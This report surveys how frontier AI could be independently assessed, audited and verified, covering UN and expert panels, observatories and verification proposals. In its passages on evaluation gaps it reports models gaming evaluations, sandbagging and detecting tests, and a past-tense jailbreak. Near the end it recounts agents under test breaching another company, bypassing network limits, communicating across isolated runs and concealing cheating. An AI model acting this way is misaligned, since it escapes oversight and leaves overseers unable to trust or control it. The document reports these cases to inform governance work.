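# Independent scientific assessment and auditing of advanced AI, and how they relate to intergovernmental institutions

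## What assessment, audit and verification mean

In independent assessment and auditing of advanced AI, people outside the companies that build the most capable systems examine what those systems can do, what harm they might cause and whether the companies keep their promises. These systems are called frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems that perform at or near the current best. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also includes systems up to a year behind the best. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all of the leading models (The National, *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation*, 2026).

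AI companies test their own models, publish some of the results and withhold much of the detail. This secrecy is sometimes justified, because an exact description of a safeguard also helps people trying to get around it. But it leaves governments, customers and insurers to decide how far to trust claims they cannot check. The first report of the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, quoted in The Indian Express article *Why the UN's first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, described the institutions for independent capability and risk assessment as "embryonic".

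Several kinds of body have offered to fill the gap, and their advocates use overlapping terms for at least five different jobs.

| Task | Question | Usual product |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | What is known, and where do experts disagree? | A periodic report without policy recommendations |
| Observation | What is happening? | A running record of systems, incidents, investment and effects |
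| Evaluation | What can this model do, and how does it behave? | Test results |
| Audit | Does this company do what it says? | A conclusion with a stated level of confidence |
| Verification | Do the parties keep a rule they accepted? | A judgement of compliance or non-compliance |

### Five tasks and one claim

Suppose a developer announces that its new model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack. What could assessment, audit and verification each show about that claim?

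A panel doing scientific assessment would read the research, weigh it and write down what it supports, without examining the model itself. (Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" much more loosely, for any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or company.) The UN panel reported documented cases of criminals using AI systems to assist in cyberattacks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. A minister who has read that will question the word "cannot" more closely, but still won't know whether this developer is right about this model. Assessment is also slow, partly by choice. According to The National, the panel's co-chair Maria Ressa told reporters that the panel required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, and that evidence often reaches policymakers too late.

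Observers test the claim against what happens in the world. If investigators traced a serious intrusion to the model and a standing body recorded the case, a single reliable record could refute the claim. In October 2026, around 400 scientists asked for a registry of significant security incidents, according to the news agency Report in *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026). An empty registry would be much weaker evidence for the claim, because attackers do not file reports, victims may never learn what tools the intruder used, and people have had little time to misuse a newly released model.

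*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation as the empirical assessment of models and systems to establish their safety properties, capabilities and risks. The methods include benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. For the cyber claim, an evaluator might test whether the model can break into a simulated company network.

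A developer's claim that a model "cannot" do something may mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but refuses to use it. An evaluator who can query only the public product sees a refusal and learns little about the underlying skill, which is why Brundage and colleagues list versions with minimal safeguards among the things a company might have to hand over. If the model has the skill, the claim depends on its safeguards, and a tester's failure to break them is weak evidence that they will hold. Similarly, if penetration testers, whom companies hire to attack their own networks, break in easily, the defences are poor, but if they fail while simulating a state's hackers, the real ones might still succeed. An evaluator can therefore refute the developer's claim or support it, but cannot prove it. The result also applies only to the set-up tested, since the risk from an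 autonomous system depends on its credentials, tools and network access as well as on the model, as Biometric Update points out in *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

An auditor examines the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the job as rigorous third-party checking of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. An audit therefore often includes evaluation. *Audit Cards* (2025) makes the same distinction, calling evaluation the underlying assessment that auditors run on a model. It also separates audits of models from audits of a company's governance or of particular applications. To check the cyber claim, an auditor would want to know whether the company tested the version it released, whether it left out bad results, and whether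 anybody reads the alerts from the system meant to catch misuse.

How much readers should trust an audit's conclusion depends on what the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels. At the lowest, which they regard as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors at the highest level could rule out materially significant deception, but the upper two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Even a good audit has limits that readers tend to forget. If it checks only whether a company kept its promises, a company that promised only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system" will pass, so the auditor also needs an outside standard. The conclusion also becomes outdated, in some respects within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it.

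Verification is the most confusing of these terms. Brundage and colleagues use it for confirming any specific claim, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts audits and certification as verification too, because both check whether claims about a model hold. People who work on arms control mean something narrower. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from UNIDIR (the UN's disarmament research institute) and VERTIC (a London research centre on verification), defines it as gathering and analysing information to judge whether parties comply with an agreement. That narrower sense is the useful one for comparing institutions. In the example, it means there is nothing to verify until somebody accepts a rule, because the developer has only made a claim.

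If states agreed to keep any model off the mass market if it scored above a set level on a common cyber test, verifiers would need to establish that the score was real, that the model running in the data centres was the one the testers saw, and that nobody had trained another model on undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this problem into checking declared uses of large-scale computing and ruling out undeclared ones. Many of the ideal tools do not exist yet, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) argues that greater access, such as physical inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them.

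Even if all that works, it shows only that the model scored below the threshold, not that it cannot help with a serious attack. Baker and colleagues stress that whether the threshold is in the right place is a separate question that needs its own analysis. Drawing on older treaties, UNIDIR and VERTIC warn that verification cannot replace enforcement, and that a state that breaks the rules may exploit the system to claim a "clean bill of health". A company could use a pass on an easy test in much the same way.

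### Independent of whom?

Nearly everyone in this debate wants the checkers to be independent, and nearly everyone means something slightly different by it.

Independence from companies, the most familiar kind, means that the examiner does not depend on the developer for money, goodwill or a future job. Independence from governments means that no official can dictate or suppress a finding. Independence from whoever acts on the findings gets the least attention. A regulator that has just licensed a model has a reason not to find that the licence was a mistake, and examiners will face more pressure over a finding that automatically triggers a ban than over one that goes into a report.

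A body can be independent in one of these ways without the others. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, is part of the government and does not work for developers. A private auditor paid by its client is independent of government but depends on the client. Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI serve in a personal capacity, and the UN neither reviews nor approves their findings, according to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Although the General Assembly appointed its members, the panel makes no policy, so it is also separate from those who act.

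Many bodies both make findings and act on them, and this is not obviously a bad idea. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies, sets their standards, inspects them and punishes misconduct. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body for frontier AI, funded by AI companies and with a majority of independent board members. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, but later a model would have to pass the body's tests to enter the American market. The body would then control market access as well as test models. Where verification tools can also be used for enforcement, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

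These kinds of independence have drawbacks and can conflict with each other. An examiner that refuses company money usually needs money from a government or a donor. One with few ties to powerful institutions may find that no one is obliged to give it access.

Evaluators can also depend on others in practical ways. Adan and colleagues count evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators must also be able to run and repeat tests and sustain their work over time. Their example is a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom. Kenya's AI Safety Institute wrote new test tasks about scams such as phishing and impersonation, prepared the Kiswahili version of the test data and helped to analyse the cybersecurity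 results. No published record shows Kenya running a model, though Adan and colleagues concede that this does not settle whether it could have repeated the work alone. Still, an institute that writes a test but cannot run it could not recheck our developer's claim after the next update.

### Where a body gets its authority

If the developer in the example refuses to show its test records, how the examining body was created largely determines who can force it to.

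States create some bodies by treaty, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Its founding statute authorizes it to apply safeguards to an arrangement between states "at the request of the parties", according to VERTIC's *The IAEA and Nuclear Disarmament Verification* (2015). A treaty can give inspectors strong rights, but only over states that join. An AI treaty would apply to a developer through its home government.

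A UN General Assembly resolution is quicker to pass and weaker. The General Assembly created the UN panel through a resolution in August 2025. A resolution can give experts a mandate and a secretariat, but it does not oblige a company to let them in. The Security Council can go further, though any of its five permanent members can veto such a step. It set up inspection commissions for Iraq, to which UNIDIR and VERTIC devote a chapter.

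National law is the most direct way to get access to a company's files. The US Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002. Dario Amodei, who leads the developer Anthropic, wants a federal AI agency based on the US aviation regulator, with statutory power to block unsafe models. National law has limited reach abroad, a weakness the accounting board partly overcomes by coordinating with audit regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions.

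Private bodies rely on contracts and reputation. The safety mark of Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing organisation, appears on 22 billion products a year. Brundage and colleagues credit customer demand for some of that success, but note that product testing has often needed legal mandates before everyone took part. Many bodies mix the types. For example, Hassabis's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private organisation that the securities industry funds and the US government oversees.

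### From Bletchley to the autumn of 2026

The proposal to separate expert consensus from rule-making predates most of the bodies now competing over these roles. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) proposed one commission to establish a scientific position and a different organisation to set standards and possibly monitor compliance. That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which led to the expert-written International AI Safety Report, and the British and American governments announced their own safety institutes. An international network of institutes followed and ran joint tests. The UN created its panel in August 2025, and *Frontier AI Auditing* argued for private auditors in January 2026. In June, according to Biometric Update, a US directive led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for all users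 for 18 days. In July, Hassabis published his plan, and agents under test at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks UN members to explore an international institution that could enable verification. Five days later, Singapore proposed a UN framework convention. In November, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argued for limits on development that outsiders could verify and audit. The General Assembly has scheduled an informal plenary on responsible AI for 15 December, ahead of a global dialogue in May 2027.

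There are five positions on who should assess, audit or verify advanced AI. Some people want independent experts to run an observatory and write a regular report, while others would put scientific assessment under the United Nations. Some favor private auditors under public supervision, and others want government institutes to do the testing instead. A more ambitious proposal is an international verification agency. Advocates of these positions disagree about whether auditors can be independent of the companies they examine, whether outsiders can see enough, early enough, to make a difference, and how to divide the work between expert bodies and bodies that answer to states.

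## The case for an expert-led observatory and report

Some people who want outside checks on advanced AI would start with a body with no power over anyone. Scientists would run it, collect facts about AI systems and their effects, and publish them for governments to use as they see fit. Governments could nominate some of the scientists but would not write the findings.

Countries can join an observatory without agreeing on policy, which is part of its appeal. *The Case for a Global AI Observatory (GAIO), 2023* (Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, 2023) noted that China had just proposed to ban language models with content that "subverts state power", while the United States would probably want maximum freedom. Governments that disagree this much won't write common rules quickly, but both could use the same record of accidents.

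An expert-led report keeps officials out of the drafting because negotiation can soften scientific findings. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change line by line, and critics have accused the panel of making overly optimistic predictions for the sake of compromise, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024).

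### The Global AI Observatory

Mulgan and Malone, who study collective intelligence at University College London and MIT, published their plan with four co-authors in July 2023. The observatory's members would include governments, scientific bodies and universities. Members would nominate the contributors, and scientists would do most of the work. The plan leaves open whether members would also approve the annual report. This matters because a government that can delay a report has some control over it, even if scientists write the draft.

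The observatory would have six functions, starting with a standardised database of incidents. Each entry would record what the system was for, how people used it, and how the developer had trained and evaluated it. No single party has all of this information. Victims, hospitals, banks and the police know about the harm, the company that deployed the system has the logs, and the developer knows how it trained and tested the model.

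Existing AI incident databases are most informative about the harm caused. Apollo Research (2024), a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, names the Partnership on AI's AI Incident Database and the OECD's incident monitor. Users of the OECD monitor can filter incidents by industry, type and level of harm, and who was harmed. The monitor finds incidents through news reports, so it misses what journalists miss, and its trends are hard to interpret. According to The Standard's *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, media-reported incidents involving harmful AI-generated content have increased substantially since 2021. That increase could come from more harm or from more reporters looking for it.

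The observatory would also keep a registry of the AI systems with the largest social and economic effects, measured by how many people they affect, how many hours people spend with them and how much is at stake. Developers and the companies that build products on their models hold most of this data. Epoch AI, an independent research organisation, does part of this job by identifying "notable" models. A model qualifies if, for example, it sets a benchmark record, has over a million monthly users or cost more than $1 million to train.

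A registry based on use would leave out a dangerous model that its developer has not released. *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, points out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a pre-release model, according to Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*. Mulgan and colleagues would ideally like the observatory to set rules for access to models, which would help with this problem. But the observatory would then be doing more than observing, and states would have to give it the power to set them.

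The third function is to provide shared data on AI spending, locations, fields and uses. Companies, investors and cloud providers hold the financial records, so outsiders must rely on estimates. Stanford University's AI Index gathers many of these figures every year, the OECD's policy observatory tracks national policies, and Epoch AI estimates training costs. Developing a leading model now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bengio and colleagues report that the cost has grown about 3.5-fold each year since 2020.

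Working groups would then study AI's effects on jobs, education, media and healthcare. Independent scientists depend least on AI companies for this work, because employers, schools, hospitals and statistical offices hold much of the data. For example, Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real medical interactions in which models with strong benchmark scores still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The UN's scientific panel now studies much of this. Its preliminary report covered health, education, the economy and child safety, among other subjects, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

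The fifth function is to offer governments policy options and model laws. It would need the texts of laws and evidence on how they work in practice, and governments hold most of both. This function fits badly with the others because Mulgan and colleagues also want the observatory to concentrate on facts and leave prescription to governments. A scientist who has drafted a model law has a stake in finding that it works. *The world needs a global AI observatory*, a shorter version by Mulgan, Malone and colleagues, omits this function and the data on spending.

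Finally, the observatory would publish an annual report on the state of AI, with predictions and scenarios for technologies likely to arrive in the next two or three years. The report's writers would need everything the observatory collects through its other functions, plus the research literature. The International AI Safety Report now does much of this, though it does not discuss which policies governments should choose.

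### Apollo Research and the science of evaluation

A government could have all six functions and still not know whether the tests of AI models are sound. Apollo Research addressed this problem in March 2024, when it sent a UN advisory body a plan for a UN AI Observatory.

Apollo wants the observatory to support a "science of evaluations" and names two problems for it to work on. The first is accuracy, meaning whether a test measures the intended property rather than a stand-in for it. A model might pass a multiple-choice virology exam by exploiting shortcuts in the questions, yet be little help in a laboratory. The second is consistency, meaning whether a test gives the same result when someone rewords the prompts or trains the model a little further.

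Apollo also wants researchers to keep testing systems after release, because updates and new access, such as to the internet, can change the risk. The observatory would hold a yearly research conference, identify gaps in the research and help scientists find computing power, but it would not run the tests itself.

A protected channel would connect the national institutes that test models. Countries may disagree, for example, about how much a developer can change a released model before it needs retesting, and a company could exploit the difference. Apollo also thought it unlikely that all countries would have robust testing within five years, so the others could learn from those that do.

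Apollo's incident database would include near misses, which a monitor based on news reports will rarely catch because they have no visible effects for journalists to report. Companies would report directly to the database, and national databases would share their records. Where a country had no database, the observatory would collect the reports and pass them to the government. Researchers could earn bounties for reporting harms, and whistleblowers would have secure channels in states that agreed to them.

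Apollo works in evaluation and would benefit from a larger field, but its worries about the quality of tests have held up well. Its plan for using incident reports is weaker. Apollo calls the observatory's remit "light-touch", but the observatory would help coordinate interventions, such as quickly taking a harmful system off the market in other regions. Companies will hesitate to report near misses to a body that might help withdraw their products.

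### How the International AI Safety Report works

Governments at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 gave the International AI Safety Report its mandate, and the British government commissioned it. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. His team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024, then published full editions in January 2025 and February 2026.

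More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The writers then sent a consolidated draft to a group of senior researchers, to companies and civil society organisations, and to an Expert Advisory Panel. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of that panel. The nominating countries include China, India, Kenya and Brazil but not the United States, although many of the writers and senior advisers work at American universities.

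The panel gives technical feedback, which the writers incorporate "where appropriate". The writers jointly have full discretion over the content, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the report. A government's nominee can therefore object to a finding but cannot block it. Pouget and colleagues report that the interim version carried a brief dissent from the Irish representative, who was concerned that its general tone was "excessively negative". The writers make no policy recommendations.

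The report's administration is less separate from government. Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute run the secretariat together with Mila, a Montreal research institute, and the British Crown owns the copyright.

Bengio's team found that one report a year was not enough, because important changes can happen within months and sometimes weeks. It therefore began publishing shorter Key Updates between editions. The first, on capabilities and risks, came out on 15 October 2025 (PR Newswire, 2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, followed on 25 November. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the second update found that the number of companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, but that nobody could be sure how well the frameworks worked.

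The February 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems and drops its predecessor's coverage of bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, partly to complement the UN panel.

### Gaps in the evidence and in testing

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world.

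Some tests do not measure what they are meant to, and others miss harms that appear only in use. In one study, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. For example, researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

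Test results are becoming harder to interpret because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. In experiments, some have also underperformed when tested. A good result may therefore mean that the model is safe, that the test was poor or that the model detected the test.

Developers already make decisions on this weak evidence. In 2025 several of them released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That precaution seems sensible, but each developer decided for itself how much risk to accept, and Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate such decisions before release.

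Researchers also cannot tell how well current practices reduce risk, because too few companies monitor their systems after release or report incidents. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks describing what they will do if a model becomes dangerous. Outsiders have barely assessed whether the companies follow these frameworks, because most of the frameworks are new, public information is scarce and standardised external audits do not exist. Bengio and colleagues also want more research on how risks vary between regions, especially in Asia, Africa and Latin America.

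This list is useful for anyone designing an observatory. Better incident data would fill some of the gaps, and Apollo's research programme might narrow others, but reading more papers will not show whether a company followed its own framework.

### The argument for two tracks

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and a University of Oxford research group brought experts together to discuss who should continue this work. In the resulting paper, Pouget and colleagues argue that no single body can do all of it, because the aims conflict. A process that includes every country will be slow. One that covers every topic will lose focus, but one that covers only the risks of advanced AI will frustrate countries that worry more about missing the benefits. Scientists who insist on peer-reviewed research will miss the newest information, much of which companies keep to themselves.

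They therefore recommend two reports. The UN would produce a broad one every few years, covering benefits as well as risks, and member states would help write it. Negotiating the text would be slow, but officials who have argued over it are more likely to accept it and act on it. The second report would come out at least once a year and deal only with the risks of advanced AI. Independent academics would control the text, and policymakers would do little more than endorse the questions. This report would resemble Bengio's, but with more countries, more sources of data and a permanent host institution.

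Pouget and colleagues assess three possible hosts for the expert report: the network of national AI safety institutes, the OECD, and the International Science Council (a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies). They rate how robust each would be, meaning how well it could keep working through political and commercial disputes, but stress that the ratings are tentative.

| Host | Competent | Independent | Robust | Globally inclusive |
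|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The two reports would share some experts and events, and the UN could formally request the expert report as an input. But neither report's publication should depend on the other's, since a deadlock at the UN would then delay both.

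Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against a purely scientific body, but the UN's panel is close to one, since its findings do not need government approval. They also expected a UN process to be slow, but the panel reported on the July 2026 Hugging Face breach that September. The case for a narrow, technical report still holds, but the claim that only a body outside the UN could write one quickly looks weaker than it did in 2024. There are now two expert-led reports, and Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. The one he chairs still had its secretariat in a British government institute and in Mila when its 2026 edition came out.

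### Political legitimacy

Critics of an expert-led body ask why governments should accept findings they had no part in writing. Pouget and colleagues raise much of this objection themselves. Only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, took part in the interim report, and Britain alone set the procedure that gave the chair control of the text.

The countries left out may also want different questions answered. A speaker at the United Nations cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the Global South, have no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The speaker argued that the countries and companies with the most computing power also have more influence over which risks researchers measure and which languages they test in. This complaint is more serious than one about seats on a panel, because it concerns what scientists find out. A report can accurately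 describe the research it reviews and still contain little about how models behave in Kiswahili.

Defenders can reply that the advisory panel already includes members from several poorer countries, though those members only advise. A broader UN report could also cover questions that a narrow one omits. A good report can influence governments that did not help produce it. Pouget and colleagues give the example of the Stern Review, a study of the economics of climate change that the British government commissioned and published in 2006. The UN drew on it widely without any formal arrangement.

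The missing American nominee may do more damage, since American companies build most of the leading models. But a more official body would not necessarily win American support. In September 2026 President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. That complaint is hard to apply to a body that only publishes facts. Weak legitimacy would be a severe problem for an institution that could ban a model, but for one that only informs, it means that some governments will ignore the findings, which they could do anyway.

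### Dependence on what companies publish

The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that much of what the scientists would need stays inside the companies, such as details of a model's training data and of the safety problems that came up during development. Independent scientists cannot afford to build a rival model to check for themselves. Pouget and colleagues criticised the interim report for relying solely on published sources, with no way to take in proprietary or classified data. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2026 edition and could correct mistakes, but nothing obliged them to reveal information the writers had not found.

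Pouget and colleagues suggest that trusted intermediaries, possibly the national AI safety institutes, receive confidential data from companies and filter, aggregate and anonymise it for the scientists. One participant in their workshop reported real interest from industry. Companies would still choose what to hand over unless a law required it, and voluntary disclosure has had mixed results. Under a reporting framework that the G7 countries set up and the OECD piloted, at least 20 developers have published reports on how they manage risk, but Bengio and colleagues found substantial variation among them.

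Whistleblowers could provide information without the companies' cooperation. Mulgan and colleagues propose copying the American government's generous rewards for employees who report harmful or illegal actions. An observatory could offer a reward, but it would need national law to protect an employee from dismissal or a lawsuit.

Some governments have begun to require more disclosure. California's law on frontier AI covers safety frameworks and incident reporting, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes reporting serious incidents. Bengio and colleagues think it is too early to assess the effects of these measures in detail. If the incident reports reach scientists in a usable form, they would improve an incident database far more than better news searches would.

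The objection is therefore weaker for AI's effects on jobs, schools and hospitals, where scientists can gather their own evidence. It is strongest for a developer's claims about its own model. Scientists can point out that nobody outside the company has checked such a claim, which helps a government decide what to require. But to find out whether the claim is true, they need someone with a contract or a legal right to see the company's records.

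## The case for a scientific panel under the United Nations

Supporters of a UN panel argue that governments would be more likely to believe its findings than those of an independent group of experts, though it has no more power to open a company's records. When a finding would leave a government with less money or influence, its officials look for a reason to dismiss it, and one of the easiest is that a few rich countries chose the people who wrote it. Supporters want to remove that excuse by giving every state a part in creating the panel, which they think is necessary for governments to accept an assessment. Governments could still disagree about what to do, but they would argue from the same facts. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, called the first report's account of AI's unequal effects "impossible to set aside" in a press release from the Independent International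 Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

States can take part in a scientific panel to different degrees. They can vote to create it, help choose its experts, write its rules and approve its text. Governments take part in all of these at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the best-known model for such a panel. When they created the UN's AI panel, however, they gave up control of the text.

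### How governments approve climate science

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988, and 195 governments now belong to it. It assesses published research rather than doing its own. Member governments agree the outline of each report, and both they and observer organisations nominate scientists. A bureau elected by the governments then picks the authors, who send drafts for comment first to other experts and then to experts and governments together.

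The full reports run to thousands of pages, so the authors also draft a summary for policymakers of a few dozen pages. Government delegates approve this summary line by line, in a session that can last a week or two. They need consensus, so one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. The authors attend the session and can refuse wording that contradicts the underlying chapters. Delegates can therefore soften or delete a finding, but they should not be able to insert a false one.

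This procedure makes it awkward for a government to deny findings that its own delegate agreed to. Governments also tend to use reports they asked for. In 2015 the countries negotiating the Paris Agreement invited the IPCC to report on 1.5 degrees of warming, and delegates approved the summary in October 2018.

Even so, approving a report evidently doesn't commit a government to supporting it. Two months after approving that report, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to let a UN climate conference "welcome" it.

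The procedure also removes content. In 2014 delegates could not agree on how to group countries in a summary about cutting emissions, so they dropped figures that showed emissions by national income. The figures stayed in the full report, where few ministers would look. This raises the worry that delegates are most likely to remove the facts that show who is responsible, which is more specific than the complaint, passed on by Pouget and colleagues, that compromise makes the IPCC too optimistic.

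The biggest obstacle to copying the IPCC for AI is that its full assessments come out years apart. The last two came out in 2013–14 and 2021–23. Most of a five-year-old climate report is still right, but AI changes too quickly for a report on it to stay accurate that long. The best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, according to the preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

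### How the UN built its AI panel

The UN General Assembly set the panel's rules in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Each year they must produce a summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and they can add thematic briefs when they think them necessary.

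A non-prescriptive panel can report that nobody outside a company has checked the company's safety claims, but it cannot tell governments to require a check. The General Assembly also excluded military AI from the panel's scope.

No more than two panel members can share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures current. The General Assembly did not say which interests should disqualify a candidate, so a company employee can join as long as no more than one colleague does.

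The Secretary-General, António Guterres, held an open call that drew more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them, and he recommended 40, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). The members come from 37 countries, with two each from China, Germany and the United States. In March 2026, Guterres told them that their assessments should be independent of every government, company and institution, including the UN (Guterres, *AI panel races against time*, 2026).

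The General Assembly usually makes appointments like these without a vote, but on 12 February 2026 the United States asked for one. The vote was 117 in favour and 2 against, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The other 72 member states did not vote.

The American representative called the panel and the related talks on AI governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of the panel's Russian member. Ukraine's representative said this member had close links to Russian institutions and helped to manage a state-owned bank.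 Paraguay voted against and Tunisia abstained, but the UN's account of the meeting includes no explanation from either.

Better rules on conflicts of interest could have met Ukraine's complaint, which was about one appointment, but no change of design would have met the American objection to the panel's existence. The panel cannot set rules or enforce standards, according to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, but the American complaint is still a serious problem for the theory behind the panel. The United States, whose companies build most of the leading models, had as much chance as any other country to help create the panel and has two nationals on it, yet rejected it.

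The General Assembly also did not set most of the panel's procedures. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of all member states decides how the experts prepare reports and handle conflicts of interest. Governments could not agree on a full set of principles for the AI panel and passed a vague resolution instead, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Britain's representative asked the panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and manage disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

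The vagueness has probably helped the scientists. They claimed full discretion over the content of their first report and described the report as a broad consensus in which no member had to endorse every point.

### What the panel has found

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. It found that testing is hard, that companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mostly see the results that companies choose to share. It concluded that without independent testing of the kind that drug and aircraft makers face, confidence in a model's safety depends largely on the developer's goodwill. The panel cites the International AI Safety Report for this point, so its assessment of testing partly repeats that expert-led report to a larger audience.

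The panel was most useful on AI agents, which plan and act with little supervision. It concluded that evaluators should test the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users, and that tests of a single agent cannot reveal what several agents might do together.

Better methods exist, but they are expensive or require more access to the model. An evaluator can build a realistic environment and watch an agent carry out a long task, but this costs far more than a quiz, and few organisations have paid for it. Researchers can also train a second program to read a model's internal activity and estimate whether the model is being honest. Outsiders can check a closed model this way only if its developer lets them see that activity.

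The panel found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, so their governments could not do this work even with access. It also counted more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to corporate codes of ethics, and found that their effectiveness is rarely measured.

Its figures on concentration help explain why. In 2025, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models, those in China produced 35, and those in the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies produced 91% of the total. The United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15%. At some steps in making AI chips, a single company has at least 80% of the world market.

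These numbers are the best argument for a UN panel. A country that cannot build, inspect or audit the systems it uses has to rely on others' judgement, and it has reason to prefer a body it helped appoint. If governments had reviewed the text line by line, they might also have tried to remove these numbers, as they did with the emissions figures in 2014.

In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on the agents that broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests. The brief reports that between May and July the agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep separate, and cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards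 As AI Agents Advance* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a tool that nobody had designed for the purpose. Only weeks earlier, the panel had warned about the limits of testing agents one at a time.

The brief uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, restrain or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. It could result from a combination of three things: a goal that conflicts with what people want, the ability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found all three in this incident.

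The panel gave two explanations for what happened. The simpler one is that OpenAI neglected basic cybersecurity, with failures in network isolation, the handling of passwords and keys, monitoring and response. If that were the only cause, better security would fix the problem. The second explanation, which worried the panel more, is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do.

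On this second account, better models could make things worse. A system that gives a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge improves as it learns more, but according to a passage from the brief in Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, a system pursuing the wrong goal gets better at pursuing it.

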